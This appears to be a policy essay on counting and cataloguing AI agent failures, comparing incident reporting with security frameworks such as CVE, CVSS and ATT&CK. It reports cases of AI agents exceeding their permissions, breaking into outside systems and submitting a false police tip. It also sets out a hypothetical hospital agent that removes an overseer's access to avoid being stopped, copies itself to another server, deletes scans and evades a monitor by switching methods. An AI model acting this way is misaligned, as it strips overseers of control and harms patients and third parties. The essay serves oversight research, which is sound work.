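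*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar op-ed by the co-founder of a security company, calls the exclusion of adversaries a blind spot. A company whose data an agent has leaked will care little whether the agent was following a stranger's hidden instruction or acting by itself. The exclusion makes sense if the agencies want to learn when agents depart from their instructions unprompted, because a hijacked agent is poor evidence of that. But investigators then have to establish the cause before they can count the event, and a hidden instruction may be hard to find.

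The practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies ask these organisations to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA after meeting any legal duties. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Developers should also warn anyone whose systems the agent compromised, preserve logs and model weights, and have people verify the key facts. Any AI models used to cross-check the evidence should come from a different family from the one under investigation. METR's investigation at OpenAI lacked this safeguard.

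### Duties to report

Some reports are compulsory. Slides from the same May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish *information sharing*, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from *incident reporting*, a formal notice to a public authority. Three sets of rules impose the second on developers of the most advanced models:

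| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
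| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These rules would produce different incident counts for the same year. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so in California it could qualify only under the deception clause, if at all, while in Europe it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of the triggers also require harm to have occurred, so a developer whose agent nearly escaped would often have no legal duty to report it, although the October practices cover such cases.

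On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But a week later, the three agencies published notification as a voluntary practice. The Vanguard USA describes a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

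### How many cases came to light in 2026

The TechRadar op-ed counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents during training or evaluation, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. It says the true number is probably over 80. It does not itemise either total, and the companies' disclosures are hard to add up.

Anthropic's incident reports are the most detailed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which dated from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration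 had connected them to the real internet.

The first search had missed the fourth case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a batch. Staff noticed the batch only in August, while they were gathering material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, first scanning all of them for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. They found no further case as severe. Dividing each set of transcripts by the incidents found in it gives three very different rates:

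| Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 in the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is more than 2,500 times the last, though the events are almost the same. None of the three rates measures how readily Claude breaks into other people's systems. That would require a denominator limited to runs in which the model had a working connection and a task that a break-in might help with. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably don't meet both conditions.

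Reports of milder cases followed in October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic sorted the cases in its report into four types and described their real-world effect as minimal. According to Anderson, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

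These disclosures could amount to 10, 30 or 80 cases, depending mainly on what counts as one case. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, which could be counted as one incident or 15. AISI's July results could be counted as 19 actions or 10 runs. Four types of behaviour could include any number of events. The two companies' disclosures establish four break-ins by Claude models, the attack on Hugging Face, and a larger set of lesser cases that nobody has counted in a common unit.

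Late discovery also makes the total uncertain. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). According to the TechRadar op-ed, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim who is notified late may no longer be able to check them. More cases from 2026 will probably come out in 2027.

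Companies that search more thoroughly find more incidents. Anthropic would have reported only three break-ins if it had stopped after its first search. Ranking developers by how few incidents they disclosed would reward those that had not read their transcripts.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

For the worst scenarios the record is empty, and it would stay uninformative for a very long time even if reporting were perfect. Suppose somebody wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a certain catastrophe has a chance of more than 1% a year. If the chance were exactly 1%, a year would pass without one with probability 0.99, and *n* years in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. To reject the 1% figure, that probability has to fall to 5%:

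0.99ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

Rejecting a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe at the 5% significance level takes about 298 years without one. After five years without a catastrophe, the highest yearly chance the test does not reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, and after ten years it is still 26%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore not surprise someone who puts the yearly risk at 20% or someone who puts it at 0.01%.

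Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the years are independent and the risk is constant, and neither is true for AI. Agents in 2026 can do things that agents in 2023 could not, so a quiet 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

For smaller failures, observing many sites for one year can substitute for observing one site for many years. If 300 hospitals each run an agent for a year and none suffers a lockout, those 300 hospital-years lower the upper bound on one hospital's yearly chance of a lockout to about 1%. But if all 300 run the same model with the same hidden fault, they are closer to one trial than to 300 independent trials. This method doesn't work for a worldwide catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

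Cybersecurity specialists also have no incident data for estimating the likelihood of disasters that have never happened, such as an attack that shuts down a continent's power for a month. This does not affect ATT&CK, CVSS or the OWASP Top 10, because none of them estimates that likelihood.

### When near-misses help

Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so there may be enough of them for researchers to count. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, another op-ed, recommends that each near-miss report record the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and its effects. Other organisations could then compare cases. The op-ed also warns against reading AISI's results, which came from tests with reduced safeguards, as a failure rate for commercial products.

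A count of near-misses says nothing about a catastrophe until somebody sets out how one could lead to the other. Take the hospital lockout again, with invented numbers. For a lockout, an agent has to try to exceed its permissions, the monitor has to miss the attempt, and the staff have to fail to stop the agent once they notice. Across a group of hospitals, agents make 200 such attempts a year. The monitor misses 10 of them, and the staff stop all 10 agents in time. There has never been a lockout, so the record alone gives no figure for the last step. But suppose the staff also hold 1,000 shutdown drills on test copies of the agent and fail in two. The expected number of lockouts is then

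200 × (10/200) × (2/1,000) = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years. Nobody had to wait 50 years to estimate it. The near-misses supplied the first two figures and the drills the third.

Multiplying the three figures to get the estimate assumes that an agent that has evaded the monitor is no harder to stop than the copies in the drills. If the agents that evade monitors are also the best at resisting shutdown, the true figure could be much higher. A sceptic and a worried researcher could accept every number and still disagree about this assumption, but they could test it, for instance by running the drills only on agents that had already evaded the monitor.

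Without such a model, it is hard to know how serious a failure a near-miss could have become. The immediate risk from the false tip in Philadelphia was that a detective would waste an afternoon. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This suggests a wider connection, because the same tendency might lead a more capable agent to work around a shutdown. If it would, the small cases are evidence about that risk. But if the behaviour mostly comes from badly designed tests, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack partly suggests, even a thousand such cases would only be evidence of problems with the tests.

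A falling incident count is also ambiguous, because agents may be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. A hospital whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI may never have a near-miss. On paths like these, incident counts stop being informative before the catastrophe, so any estimate has to come from expert judgement or a risk model.

### What could be built

NIST has published a plan for part of this work in Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop. More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency intends to update its standard guide to incident response, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans to set up a standing group where organisations can exchange lessons, and to work on what technical evidence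 an incident report should contain. Participants' recommendations included common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also said that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so an incident can be impossible to reproduce. Investigators of ordinary software meet this problem less often.

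These plans cover definitions and coding better than they cover the denominator, which is the total number of agent runs. Developers could copy OWASP's approach, with each reporting how many runs of a given kind it had carried out and how many included at least one control incident. A run with 19 unsanctioned actions would count once. They would also report the test conditions, so that nobody compared a test without filters with ordinary office work. Two outsiders could separately code a sample of the transcripts and publish how often they disagreed. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that the volume of material is no longer the main obstacle.

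AISI's results already come close to this form, because they give the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action for each group of models. If another institute ran the same tasks under the same conditions on next year's models, readers could compare the results and see whether the rate had gone up.

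## Stable attack surfaces

Comparing this year's AI models with next year's is useful only if both are tested for the same failure. In software, version numbers usually show whether two systems have the same flaw. When the MOVEit flaw became public at the end of May 2023, a customer in any country could check its server's version to learn whether it had the flaw.

For the purpose of reaching agreement, an attack surface is stable if findings about it stay true long enough for other people to use them. Those people need to obtain the same version of the product, recognise the same flaw in it, and get the same result when they repeat the test.

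The CVE list depends on stable attack surfaces. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to identify at least one affected product, using details such as supplier, version and date. A record should also contain enough information to tell the flaw from similar ones, and list the versions in which the supplier has fixed it. Two flaws normally get separate numbers if somebody could fix one without fixing the other, and products that share the same faulty code share one number.

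Much of the stability in security comes from careful labelling, so it doesn't require software to change slowly. Suppliers release new versions all the time, but an old version stays as it was, so "this version has this flaw" remains true even after everyone has stopped using it. The rules do allow for a new vulnerability in an unchanged product, for instance when faster computers make an old encryption method breakable.

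### How ATT&CK changed

ATT&CK describes what attackers do, so it can't rely on product versions in the same way. The places where an attacker could strike have changed since the first model, in 2013, which dealt mainly with intruders in Windows networks. According to the 2020 edition of the design paper by Strom and colleagues, MITRE extended ATT&CK to Mac and Linux and published a separate catalogue for mobile devices in 2017, then added cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since adapted it to 5G networks.

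The table shows how the catalogue for company networks grew. The figures come from MITRE, except the two tactic counts for 2018, which come from D3 Security's *See the Evolution of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework from 2015 to Now*.

| Release | Tactics (goals) | Techniques (methods) | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9 | 96 | None |
| January 2018 | 10 | 188 | None |
| April 2018 | 11 | 219 | None |
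| October 2020 | 14 | 177 | 348 |
| April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The number of techniques fell between 2018 and 2020 only because MITRE regrouped 266 techniques into 156 broader ones with 272 sub-techniques in July 2020. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques grew from 96 to 706, more than sevenfold, while the number of goals grew from 9 to 15. Since October 2020, the combined number has grown by 34%, and MITRE has added one goal.

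Most of the six extra goals were not new to attackers either. MITRE added Initial Access, the tactic under which CISA filed the MOVEit break-in, only in April 2018, but intruders had been getting into networks before then. The tactic drew on PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of what attackers do before they are inside, and two more tactics replaced the rest of that catalogue in October 2020. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling the defences. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." The split still made work for defenders, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers how to find and relabel the custom rules it affected.

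An example from Strom and colleagues helps explain why goals last longer. An intruder on a Windows machine who wants to know what network he is on can type *ipconfig* or get the same details from PowerShell with a different command. A defender who records only the first command misses the second, though both serve the same goal, which Strom and colleagues call the "why" of a technique.

Attackers' goals look stable partly because the categories are broad. A tactic called "doing harm" would never need revising, but it would be too vague to test a product against. The goals also vary somewhat by type of system, since MITRE lists 12 tactics for mobile devices and 12 for industrial systems. And the counts reflect MITRE's editing as well as what attackers do. But the difference between sevenfold growth and six additions is large enough to hold despite these caveats. The argument's second premise,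 that security had stable attack surfaces, is roughly true of attackers' goals but false of the points they attack.

### What changes in AI systems

Developers soon replace their leading models. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May 2025. In October 2024 it also released an improved model under the existing name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a report that gives only that name could refer to either version. The dated identifiers that programmers use distinguish the two.

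Software companies replace their products often too, but researchers can still run old copies they have kept. Many leading models run only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders can't repeat a test on a model after the developer withdraws it. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR's investigators could question it. Models with published weights (the numbers that training produces) are easier to study because anyone can keep a copy.

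Even with the same model, the same test can give different results. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* notes that models won't always find the same flaws in the same source data. This matters a good deal for anyone who tries to confirm a report of bad behaviour. In AISI's tests Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Suppose that this is its true rate and that runs are independent, which AISI's were not entirely. A laboratory that repeats the test five times then has a

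(34/43)⁵ = 0.31

chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one run of 35, it would need 104. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Some ordinary software flaws are intermittent as well, and the remedy is the same: report the number of runs and the share that went wrong.

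An AI system also changes when its operator gives it different tools. The hospital's agent can't delete scans if it has permission only to read them. With ten permissions that can each be on or off, one model has 1,024 possible set-ups, and a result from one may not hold in the others. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than models alone.

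Flaws in the tools themselves are often easy to identify precisely. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. It let an attacker read a private discussion through *prompt injection*, which means giving a model text that it mistakes for instructions. The record gives the affected versions, as for any other flaw. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* has a newer case, from August 2026, in an Amazon package of tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could make the agent run code without the human consent the package normally required. Users could fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5.

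New abilities are the hardest of these changes to deal with because they can create failures that weren't possible before. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a hospital bad advice but can't lock out a technician. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and limit the ways a system might fail. AI systems have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended settings, so new kinds of failure keep appearing and are difficult to list in advance.

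Security has also had to deal with new attack surfaces. When MITRE extended ATT&CK to the cloud in October 2019, it added or updated 36 techniques. But companies had built those cloud services deliberately and written manuals for them, while a developer may find out what an AI model can do only after training it. ATT&CK's existing tactics, which describe attackers' goals, have so far covered AI-assisted attacks reasonably well. In its October 2026 release, MITRE added techniques that involve AI but kept the number of tactics at 15. This is weaker evidence that the tactics will cover agents acting on their own, since MITRE wrote them with human attackers in mind.

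### Whether a model can have a CVE

Models are so hard to pin down that a CVE number may not apply to one at all. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never should. According to NVIDIA, many proposed model CVEs concern the software that loads or serves the model and should be assigned to that software. Others concern tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where the weights and data came from. The rest concern statistical behaviour, such as a tendency to memorise training data, which NVIDIA does not count as a vulnerability because the model is working as designed.

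NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection. In the MOVEit break-in, the database correctly executed its instructions, and the fault lay in the web application that sent them. NVIDIA adds that a CVE for one model would give users little to act on, since every model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger sets off chosen behaviour. That fault is reproducible and belongs to a particular file.

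NVIDIA publishes models and sells the chips that many other models run on, so it has a commercial interest in keeping models off the CVE list. But its proposal would assign CVEs to the software that runs models, which NVIDIA also makes, so self-interest can't explain the whole argument.

The CVE Program's rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding whether to assign one based only on the type of technology, and they name AI as an example. If an organisation can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number. Other rules are closer to NVIDIA's position. Getting past an inherently imperfect defence does not normally count as a vulnerability, which would exclude many *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A product that somebody has modified to be malicious may count, which is similar to NVIDIA's exception. According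 to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the program's AI working group also emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks and false statements by its models (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally assigns no number to faults on its own servers. This is sensible insofar as OpenAI can fix such faults for everyone at once, without any action by customers. However, it leaves outside researchers without a public number for each fault.

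The published case for extending CVEs to AI comes largely from companies that sell security products. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, argues that without a common standard for AI vulnerabilities, people report them inconsistently and fix them unevenly. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for preparing the CVE Program for AI threats, and cites a US plan that encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. Both companies would probably gain business from a longer list of vulnerabilities.

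AISI's results are a better argument than either. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and five other models in none, so models don't all have the same weaknesses, and a number for one of them can be useful. A hospital choosing between these models would want to know about the difference. But a 21% rate is not a discrete flaw that somebody can repair and mark as fixed in the next version.

The comparison with databases also has a weakness, because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending a visitor's text to the database separately from the instruction, while nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a language model from obeying text it was only supposed to read. The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If a function can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise,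 a single number covers the problem. Read literally, this rule makes the dispute over prompt injection depend on whether anyone can build a secure application on a language model, which is still an open question. Under the rule, an organisation that is unsure should number the applications separately, so for now the uncertainty favours NVIDIA.

Assigning CVE numbers to flaws in AI models would do little to help the field agree on failure scenarios. The CVE rules advise against numbers for products that were never publicly available, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. A number for a flaw in one model also would not help anyone recognise the same failure in its successor. A recent pilot lets OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software, but it does not cover flaws in the models themselves.

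### What outlasts a model

When the hospital replaces its model, most of the hospital stays the same. A password that the old agent could read still opens the same account, and the network still connects to the same servers. The new agent inherits the old one's permission to delete files unless somebody withdraws it. The hospital's written limits still apply, and deleting a patient's only scan does the same harm whichever model does it.

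Some of these parts of a failure last longer than others. An administrator can look up credentials, network routes and permissions, though a new model often comes with new tools that need new permissions. A written limit lasts as long as the hospital keeps the wording, but two models may interpret the same sentence differently. The harm changes least, but nobody can work out where to intervene from a description of the harm alone.

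Other parts may disappear when the model is replaced, including the exact prompt that set off the failure, how often it happened, the reasoning that led to it and the way the agent tried to hide it. Researchers are rightly interested in these details, but a shared catalogue built mainly on them would need rewriting for each generation of models.

A catalogue built on permissions and limits would also have gaps. It would miss an agent that breaks no technical barrier but persuades a technician to give it more access, or a hospital whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI.

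### One scenario at two levels

The hospital lockout can be described by the agent's methods or by what those methods achieve:

| Step | Methods | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A user asks model A to free two terabytes | An agent that manages storage gets a routine request |
| Resistance | The agent runs a script that removes the technician from the list of administrators | The agent prevents the person in charge from stopping it |
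| Continuation | It schedules a copy of itself on server 12 | It secures another way to keep running |
| Harm | It deletes 4,000 files from a folder of old scans | Patients lose the only copies of their scans |

A year later the hospital switches to model B. When asked to free some space, the new agent tells the help desk that somebody has stolen the technician's password, and the help desk suspends his account. The agent never touches the list of administrators, so a monitor that looks for the script in the left-hand description finds nothing and reports a safe run. Someone testing for the goals still records a failure, because the technician could not stop the agent.

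To run that test, the hospital would give an agent storage permissions on a copy of its system and ask it to free some space. The technician would send a stop command halfway through. One minute later, the testers would check whether the agent was still running, whether the technician still had access, and whether the agent had deleted anything after the command. None of these checks depends on how a particular model works.

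The hospital can reuse the same test when it changes models, but it has to run the test on model B even if model A passed 100 times.

Descriptions of methods are still necessary because a monitor has to look for something specific. ATT&CK files methods under goals, and a catalogue of AI failures could do the same. The script and the false message to the help desk would be separate methods under the goal of preventing the operator from stopping the agent. When model C found a third method, the maintainers would add it without changing the goal.

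### What could be built

Developers could give every AI test result the equivalent of a product version. The record would include the model's dated identifier, tools and permissions, along with the test conditions and number of runs. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw better standards for reporting evaluations as a meaningful near-term step. Developers could also keep withdrawn models available for a few years so that approved researchers could check old findings, though this would cost money.

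Testers also need environments they can keep using as new models replace old ones. A simulated hospital could keep the same permissions, limits and stop command while file names and wording changed from one run to the next. These changes would make it harder for a model to do well just because it had seen the test in training. They would not fully prevent a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it.

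A catalogue also needs a way to change without making old reports unreadable. MITRE keeps earlier versions of ATT&CK online, as its *Version History* shows, and records which new entry replaces an old one, so a reader who finds an old name in a report can look up its replacement. In April 2026, for example, MITRE replaced "Default Credentials" in the industrial catalogue with a more specific entry under "Insecure Credentials".

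MITRE publishes a major release about every six months, which may be too slow when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. The maintainers of an AI catalogue could publish a provisional entry as soon as tests revealed a new kind of failure, then confirm, merge or withdraw it at the next regular release.

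## Institutions that name, fund and require

An AI catalogue with provisional entries and regular releases would need an organisation to publish it, money for its staff, and a reason for rival companies to use it. Computer security had all three, which suggests an alternative to the argument's second premise. The security frameworks may have spread because an organisation issued the names, someone paid for their upkeep, and powerful customers required their use. The years before 1999 are a good test of this, because computer security then had attackers and records of flaws but no common names.

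### Classifications that did not spread

Researchers began to classify security flaws in the 1970s. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes the two main early projects. RISOS, at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories, sorted flaws into seven categories and described 17 flaws in three operating systems. Protection Analysis, at the University of Southern California, recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, but it never published the database, which has since been lost. Landwehr and his colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, documented 50 flaws and asked how, when and where each had entered its system. They chose old cases that were already public, partly to avoid helping attackers.

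None of these schemes became a common language, partly because analysts could not apply them consistently. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) showed that each of two flaws fitted several categories under RISOS, Protection Analysis and a later scheme. Suppose a program checks that a user is allowed to write to a file, then opens the file a moment later, and an attacker swaps the file in between. One analyst can correctly call this a timing fault and another can correctly call it an authorisation fault.

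Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw add in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* that the categories were too generic for working programmers and dealt mostly with operating systems. An analyst who didn't know how a flaw had got into a program also couldn't answer Landwehr's first question.

This history fits neither explanation well. The researchers had real flaws to study and still did not agree, so evidence alone was not enough. Official backing was not enough either, since RISOS came from a national laboratory and the 1994 scheme from a naval one.

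### One flaw, three names

The scheme that did spread began when MITRE's security staff wanted to combine results from several suppliers' intrusion detectors and scanners, which check a network for known flaws. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One supplier called it "nfs-guess" and another "NFS file handle guessing check". The emergency response team CERT had covered it, along with other flaws, in an advisory named after the patches. For NFS as a whole, one database had 20 entries, a second had 4, and a scanner made 13 separate checks, so nobody could tell from these counts how many NFS flaws there were.

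MITRE could have translated each database into every other one. With *n* databases, this takes

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

translations, which is 45 for ten databases and 780 for forty. If everyone translates into one central list instead, ten databases need 10 translations and forty need 40.

Mann and Christey proposed that each entry in the central list should have only a unique name and a description long enough to tell the flaw from others. They left out other fields because each one would have given people something more to disagree about. They had already tried to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected, and had given up for the time being. They cited the history of chemistry in support. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, and chemists used such lists for decades before Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869.

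The plain list succeeded where classification had failed because people could agree that they meant the same flaw without agreeing on what kind of flaw it was. Each supplier could keep its own database and just add a number to each entry. Classification came later and drew on the list. Tsipenyuk and colleagues describe how Christey extended his work on CVE names into a collection of almost 300 types of weakness, which became the starting point for CWE.

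Someone still had to settle disputed entries. Suppliers had a commercial interest in their databases, and one of the most complete was under copyright, so Mann and Christey thought the list might need a "single neutral authority". MITRE, a non-profit, took on the job. According to *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999), MITRE had compiled a draft list of 663 flaws by 28 April 1999 from security tools and other public sources, including a hacker site. An editorial board of 23 people from security companies, universities and elsewhere then voted on the entries.

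The board had trouble defining "vulnerability". Some organisations ran services that revealed information about their users and saw no harm in it, while others treated the same services as a serious breach of policy. The board made progress by adopting a second word, "exposure" (the E in CVE), for a condition that could help an attacker but is not itself a vulnerability.

The draft was immediately useful. With it, Baker and colleagues could report that one tool covered 30% of the listed flaws, another 41%, and CERT's advisories 14%. Such comparisons had previously been extremely slow.

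### Suppliers who waited for demand

MITRE published the CVE list in September 1999, and security companies immediately announced compatible products, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Posts to a mailing list that October were less enthusiastic. Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, quotes Marcus Ranum of Network Flight Recorder, which made intrusion detection software. Ranum thought the list was a good start but would probably not have his team rewrite its alerts "unless there's a huge demand for it", since they would have to add more than 500 entries. Doty, who worked for a larger rival, Internet Security Systems, did not expect CVE to replace his company's database soon because it lacked details such as the operating system, as quoted in Aylward's (1999) reply under the same title.

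Both companies had staff on the CVE board, but helping to design the list had not committed them to using it. They needed customers to ask for it. The US government helped by paying for the list, which Route Fifty's *Look it up* (2003) calls "federally funded". In 2002 NIST also advised federal agencies to give weight to CVE compatibility when they bought security products.

### How CVSS found its users

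Severity scores, like names, varied between organisations. CERT, Symantec, Cisco and Internet Security Systems each had their own, based on different measurements. In July 2003, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, commissioned a common scoring system. The study group included people from all four organisations, along with Microsoft, eBay, Qualys and MITRE. The group wanted the system to be free for anyone to use. "A closed standard will not be widely implemented and will not survive," the council wrote in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004).

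That November, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2004) wrote to President Bush recommending that all federal departments use CVSS, that the Department of Homeland Security promote it worldwide, and that the government help find it a permanent home. FIRST became its custodian in 2005. Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005) lists a dozen organisations that agreed to test it, including IBM and CERT. Even so, the trade magazine CRN headlined its report *Slow-Going For Next-Generation Threat-Scoring System*.

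Two later developments made CVSS hard to avoid. The National Vulnerability Database published free scores for CVE entries, so companies did not have to calculate their own. The payment-card industry then made many businesses act on the scores. Many businesses that handle card payments must have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every three months, and the scan generally fails if it finds a vulnerability that scores 4.0 or more. A business that wants to keep taking cards has to fix the flaw, even if it disagrees with the formula. The ITU did not recommend CVSS until 2011, so its recommendation probably confirmed the adoption of CVSS more than it caused it.

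The low threshold also helps explain how an unreliable score could be so useful. The Chrome flaw scores at least 7.8 however scorers settle the two disputed answers, so it fails the card industry's scan. The shop needs scorers to agree on which side of 4.0 a flaw falls, and for many flaws they do.

### Whether requirements produce knowledge

A sceptic can object that such rules teach people to comply without teaching them about danger. SecurityWeek's *Stop Using CVSS to Score Risk* describes a flaw in a medical device that scored only 5.8, although an attacker could have used it to change a patient's dose and perhaps kill them. Manufacturers argued that a flaw with such a low score might not need a quick fix or an alert to regulators, but the score, though it came from the accepted system, did not measure the danger to the patient. The card rule also gives suppliers a reason to argue a flaw's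 score down from 4.0 to 3.9.

However, widespread use exposed faults that the designers had missed. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) acknowledge in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* that the first version of CVSS had no broad review before people started to use it. When several organisations scored the same flaws, much of their disagreement was over malicious scripts planted on web pages, because some analysts rated the damage to the website and others the damage to its visitors. FIRST's working group voted to count only damage to the website. NIST supplied statisticians to check the formulas, and the group rescored old flaws whose real significance had since become clear. Experience of actual harm therefore did inform version 2, as a check on a system already in use.

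The repair did not last. Seventeen years later, participants in Wunder and colleagues' study still disagreed about planted scripts, though over a different question. Common use made the confusion visible and measurable but did not end it.

If a rule requires a company to publish its eight answers, others can check and dispute them. A company that only has to keep its score below 4.0 has a reason to choose convenient answers and no reason to explain them. An AI regulator could therefore require developers to run a named test and publish the result with the test conditions before anybody sets a pass mark.

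### When the support faltered

The arrangements behind CVE and the database are more fragile than their wide use suggests. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its government contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. Some board members announced a foundation to end the list's dependence on one government, and CIRCL in Luxembourg promoted GCVE, a numbering scheme without a central issuer. More issuers would make the system harder to shut down. But if they numbered the same flaw independently, defenders would again have to translate between lists, as MITRE's staff did in 1999.

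The National Vulnerability Database had already built up a large backlog. From February 2024, NIST could not keep up with adding scores and flaw types to new CVE records. The number of new records rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to about 48,000 in 2025. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to process every record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. Many other flaws get a CVE number but no score from NIST.

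Names have survived the strain better than scores, partly because they take less work to produce. Hundreds of organisations can issue CVE numbers, many of them for their own products, while scoring a flaw requires an analyst to study it. Users also showed how much they valued the names when the contract nearly lapsed. People looked for another way to keep the list going, and nobody proposed going back to private names.

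### How much institutions explain

A framework seems to nearly always need a maintainer to succeed. CVE, CVSS, ATT&CK and the OWASP Top 10 all have one, while the Protection Analysis database disappeared. A framework can spread without a general rule requiring companies to use it, as ATT&CK did. CISA's reporting form, which uses ATT&CK's terms for attacks, came 11 years after ATT&CK's first public release. Requirements probably explain much of the adoption of CVSS, some of the adoption of CVE, and very little of the adoption of ATT&CK.

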